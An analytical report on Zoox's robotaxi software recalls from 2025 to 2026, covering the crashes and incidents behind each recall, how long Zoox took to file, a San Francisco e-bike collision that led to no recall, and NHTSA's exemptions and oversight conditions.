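| Recall (vehicles) | Trigger | Fault | Days from first event to filing | Fixed before filing? |
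|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, 25E019 (258) | Motorcycles hit two braking Highlanders | Unnecessarily hard braking | 323 | Yes, by four months |
| Las Vegas, 25E029 (270) | Robotaxi hits a car | Overconfident prediction | 17, or 23 to the posted version | Yes, by 8 days, or 14 |
| San Francisco, 25E037 (270) | Scooter rider hits a robotaxi, which then moves off | Losing track of a person beside the vehicle | 14 | Yes, by 1 day |
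| December 2025, 25E090 (332) | Robotaxi stops in front of the oncoming lane | Unnecessary lane crossings | 118 | Yes, by 3 days |
| July 2026, 26E044 (105) | Robotaxi enters a smoky fire scene | Failure to detect heavy smoke | 18 | No, 7 days after |

The dates come from Zoox's filings. *Zoox, Inc. Recalls Reported in 2025*, which reproduces NHTSA's data, puts the March report a day later and the December report three days earlier, but this barely changes the comparison. The July 2026 recall covered the fewest vehicles because it included only robotaxis, while the others also included Highlanders.

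### The hard-braking recall

On April 24, 2024, a Highlander driving itself in Las Vegas with a safety driver on board braked hard for a cyclist alongside. A motorcyclist who was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Highlander and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the Highlander from behind.

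Zoox reported each crash to NHTSA the next day and took what it called an "interim containment action", which it did not describe. On May 10, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. Zoox sent new software to the Highlanders on July 30 and to the robotaxis on November 7.

Zoox agreed that the braking had been unnecessary but argued that neither issue was a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was slight. It met with NHTSA at least five times between late August and February, and told the agency that neither issue had recurred since April 28 or ever occurred on a robotaxi. This is limited evidence that the original risk was low, because Zoox had taken containment measures within a day of each crash and later changed the software, which may have prevented further incidents.

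After another meeting on March 4, 2025, Zoox's Safety Committee decided on March 6 to file a recall. The company filed it on March 13, the last of the five working days the rules allow.

NHTSA counted more harm than Zoox's chronology suggests. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the investigation on March 31, found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes motorcyclists under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. The agency reached this figure by reviewing hard-braking events that Zoox had supplied. One of the four was not reportable under the order, so it would not appear in the public crash data. Another has a lower report number than the two April crashes, and since these numbers rise over time, it probably happened earlier. If so, 323 days understates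 the delay.

The dispute may explain why Zoox filed so much sooner that spring, though this is an inference, since Zoox has given no reason for the change. NHTSA closed the investigation eight days before the Las Vegas crash. Zoox had just learned that the agency could treat a few low-speed or minor collisions as grounds for a recall, even after Zoox had fixed the software. The spring faults were also quicker to fix. Zoox had new software on every vehicle within 9 days of the Las Vegas crash and 13 days of the San Francisco one, compared with more than six months in the braking case. Zoox was also preparing to open to the public and to ask NHTSA for an exemption, so it had good reason to avoid another long argument with the agency.

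Hard braking and overconfident prediction are in some ways opposite errors. A vehicle that brakes less readily is less likely to be hit from behind, but it has less room to recover if another driver does something unexpected. The first release with the Las Vegas fault went onto public roads on August 1, 2024, two days after the braking update reached the Highlanders. Zoox has not linked the fault to that update. The San Francisco tracking fault also dates from August 1, so that may just be the day a large new release went out.

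### Lane crossings and smoke

The December 2025 recall began with an incident that was at most a near miss. On August 26, a robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a time in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) states that the company then searched its field data up to December 5 and found 62 unnecessary lane crossings at or near intersections, none of which led to a collision. That is about three every five days, but Zoox did not give the miles driven, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate per mile.

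Zoox disclosed more about the causes than it had in the spring. The software had mislabeled double-parked vehicles, changed route unexpectedly and made clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. One recall can therefore cover several unrelated faults that produce the same behavior, in this case errors in both recognizing vehicles and planning maneuvers.

An update on November 7 addressed some of the crossings, and another on December 19 addressed more of the causes. The chronology includes no pause in driving. Taking 118 days is easier to defend when nobody has been hit and the company is still working out how common the problem is. But Zoox opened its robotaxis to the public in Las Vegas on September 10, so passengers were riding in them while it was still working that out.

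The smoke recall followed a single event. On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi met heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where crews had not yet placed cones. It drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A teleguidance worker guided it backwards, and the crews then closed two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox had found no other such event, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The company filed the report on July 8, before the software was finished, and relied in the meantime on operational measures to keep its vehicles away from fires. It later amended the report to add that the update had gone out on July 15.

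Reuters reported that this recall came after a letter in which NHTSA warned the industry about emergency scenes. It is unclear whether the letter arrived before Zoox's Safety Committee made its decision on July 7. Zoox had already told the agency about the event on June 25, as its exemption required.

Those terms make the fault look more serious than the event. In its August 2025 letter, NHTSA had barred the robotaxis from operating in heavy smoke, except briefly when something unexpected happens. A driverless vehicle can comply only if its software, or someone watching remotely, detects the smoke.

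### The e-bike collision that led to no recall

On the morning of April 4, 2025, four days before the Las Vegas crash, an empty robotaxi and an e-bike collided at 11th and Bryant Streets in San Francisco. Zoox told the California DMV that the robotaxi had been waiting at a red light with the cyclist in the bike lane to its right. The cyclist set off before the light changed, and the robotaxi started when it turned green. When the robotaxi was nearly through the intersection, the cyclist "abruptly veered left" and accelerated toward its front. The robotaxi braked hard, but the e-bike hit its right front fender and side. The cyclist rode to the sidewalk, stopped briefly and left. Nobody called the police, and a tow truck took the robotaxi for inspection.

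Zoox blamed the cyclist, called its vehicle's braking appropriate and described contact as "unavoidable". It used the same word for the Las Vegas crash, though it traced that crash to a defect.

The San Francisco Chronicle asked four researchers about the e-bike crash and the safety of robotaxis in general, in a story that Government Technology reprinted as *Takeaways From Robotaxi and E-Bike Accident in San Francisco*. Steven Shladover, a research engineer at UC Berkeley, thought that the cyclist was probably at fault and that a human driver couldn't have avoided the collision either. Matthew Raifman, a transportation safety researcher at the same university, thought it unclear whether the robotaxi had done better or worse than a human would have. He said that a robotaxi can see in every direction at once, but that a person might have made eye contact with the cyclist or noticed some other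 sign of a turn.

William Riggs of the University of San Francisco said more broadly that a person is probably more likely to be struck by lightning than by a robotaxi. Even if that were true, it would be of little use in understanding this crash. Scott Moura, a civil engineer at Berkeley, said that past studies had found similar crash rates per million miles for self-driving cars and human drivers, and that the companies were learning quickly from their mistakes.

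Zoox had given its video to regulators but declined to release it. By Zoox's own account, the cyclist had already jumped the light, which counts slightly against the company because it was a reason to expect further rule-breaking and leave more room. But Zoox did not say how fast the robotaxi was going, how far it was from the e-bike or when the software detected the turn, so there is no way to tell whether more caution would have helped.

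In all five recalls, Zoox had identified something its software did wrong and might do again, whatever the other person had done. It recalled the software after motorcyclists ran into the back of the two Highlanders and after the scooter rider ran into a stationary robotaxi. It also did so over the lane crossings, which hurt nobody. Blame for the crash therefore cannot explain why the e-bike case led to no recall. In that case, Zoox maintained that its software had done nothing wrong. That may well be right, but it is the company's own judgment, and the absence of a recall does not independently confirm it.

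### Two readings of the record

eWeek's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls 332 US Vehicles Due to Software Glitch* called the recalls in the industry "repeated safety failures". A more favorable reading is that Zoox looks hard for faults and reports them early. It filed three of its five recalls within about three weeks of the first event, one of them over a single encounter with smoke, and another recall before anyone had collided with anything.

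The number of recalls is not enough to tell which of these readings is right. A company with no recalls might have excellent software, or it might not be looking for problems. Recalls also cost unusually little for a company that updates its own fleet, so Zoox can file over problems that a conventional carmaker might contest. Some of Zoox's candor was also compulsory, because from August 2025 NHTSA required it to report unexpected lane departures within five business days. The agency would therefore have learned of the robotaxis' more dangerous crossings anyway.

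The pattern extends beyond Zoox. Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene*, noted that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles a month earlier. Its cars had failed to recognize freeway construction zones or closed ramps in more than a dozen incidents. Zoox acted after one incident, but it would also expect far fewer incidents with a fleet of 105 robotaxis.

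All five recalls began with an event on a public road, but Zoox could have anticipated some of the situations that exposed the faults. The lane-crossing software had been in use since March 13, 2025, more than five months before the August event, and the spring faults had gone unnoticed for longer. Some faults will inevitably surface this way, because companies test on public roads partly to meet situations they haven't thought of. That is a poor excuse for the San Francisco fault, because the Cruise crash had shown 19 months earlier what can happen when a robotaxi moves off with a person on the ground, and a developer can stage that scene with a dummy in a parking lot. Heavy smoke was foreseeable too, since NHTSA had named it in writing ten months before the fire. An unusual combination of double-parked cars and late route changes is harder to anticipate.

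The favorable reading therefore fits how Zoox responded after faults appeared, at least from April 2025 on, much better than it fits the company's testing beforehand. No later recall describes the same defect as an earlier one, which is a mildly encouraging sign that the repairs worked.

### What a recall adds after the repair

Once every vehicle has the new software, a recall does nothing further to the vehicles, but the manufacturer must still report on it. In its letter on the smoke recall, NHTSA reminded Zoox that three annual reports must follow the eight quarterly ones. Such reports mainly track how many products a manufacturer has repaired, so they are of limited use when every vehicle has already been repaired. The more important effect is on the regulator's decisions. NHTSA closed the braking investigation because of the recall and data showing that the hard-braking incidents had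 stopped, but it reserved the right to act again.

The public has not seen those data and cannot check the crash videos, the results of Zoox's simulations and road tests, or how any of the updates work. NHTSA can check much more, because the August 2025 letter requires Zoox to send it video of every crash, monthly mileage for each vehicle, and a list of events that includes every deceleration above 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²). From the mileage and events, the agency can calculate whether hard braking or remote interventions are becoming less frequent per mile. The letter does not provide for publishing the results.

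### The exemptions and public rides

Zoox applied for that exemption on June 5, 2025, two weeks after filing the San Francisco recall. It had certified that its robotaxi met federal safety standards, but NHTSA believed the standards required some driver controls and had been investigating the certification. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox argued that direct control of its fleet would let it "swiftly and completely resolve" any safety concerns. The two spring recalls were recent examples, but the public text of the request does not mention them. Neither does the public text of NHTSA's August 4 approval, although the agency withheld the attachments and parts of the letter as confidential. NHTSA also closed its investigation.

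The approval covered demonstrations only, so the rides that began in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco that November were free. On July 30, 2026, three weeks after Zoox filed the smoke recall, NHTSA granted a commercial exemption. The agency excused the robotaxi from parts of eight standards, including those on mirrors, wipers and brakes, after finding it at least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle (NHTSA, 2026).

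That finding concerned the vehicle more than its driving. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA wrote that no performance requirements exist for a driving system that replaces a human, and that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" in an exemption decision. If so, even a long history of software recalls would have mattered little to whether Zoox qualified.

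Cathy Chase, who heads a road safety group, told Axios there was "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. TTD, which represents transport unions, had urged NHTSA to refuse the exemption and demand data on every significant malfunction or remote intervention.

NHTSA kept some control through the conditions. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, Zoox must disclose major software releases, report lane departures monthly and provide crash video. The agency can also order the whole fleet off the road if it identifies an imminent safety risk. Zoox may deploy up to 5,000 robotaxis over two years, and it began charging for rides in Las Vegas on August 10, 2026.
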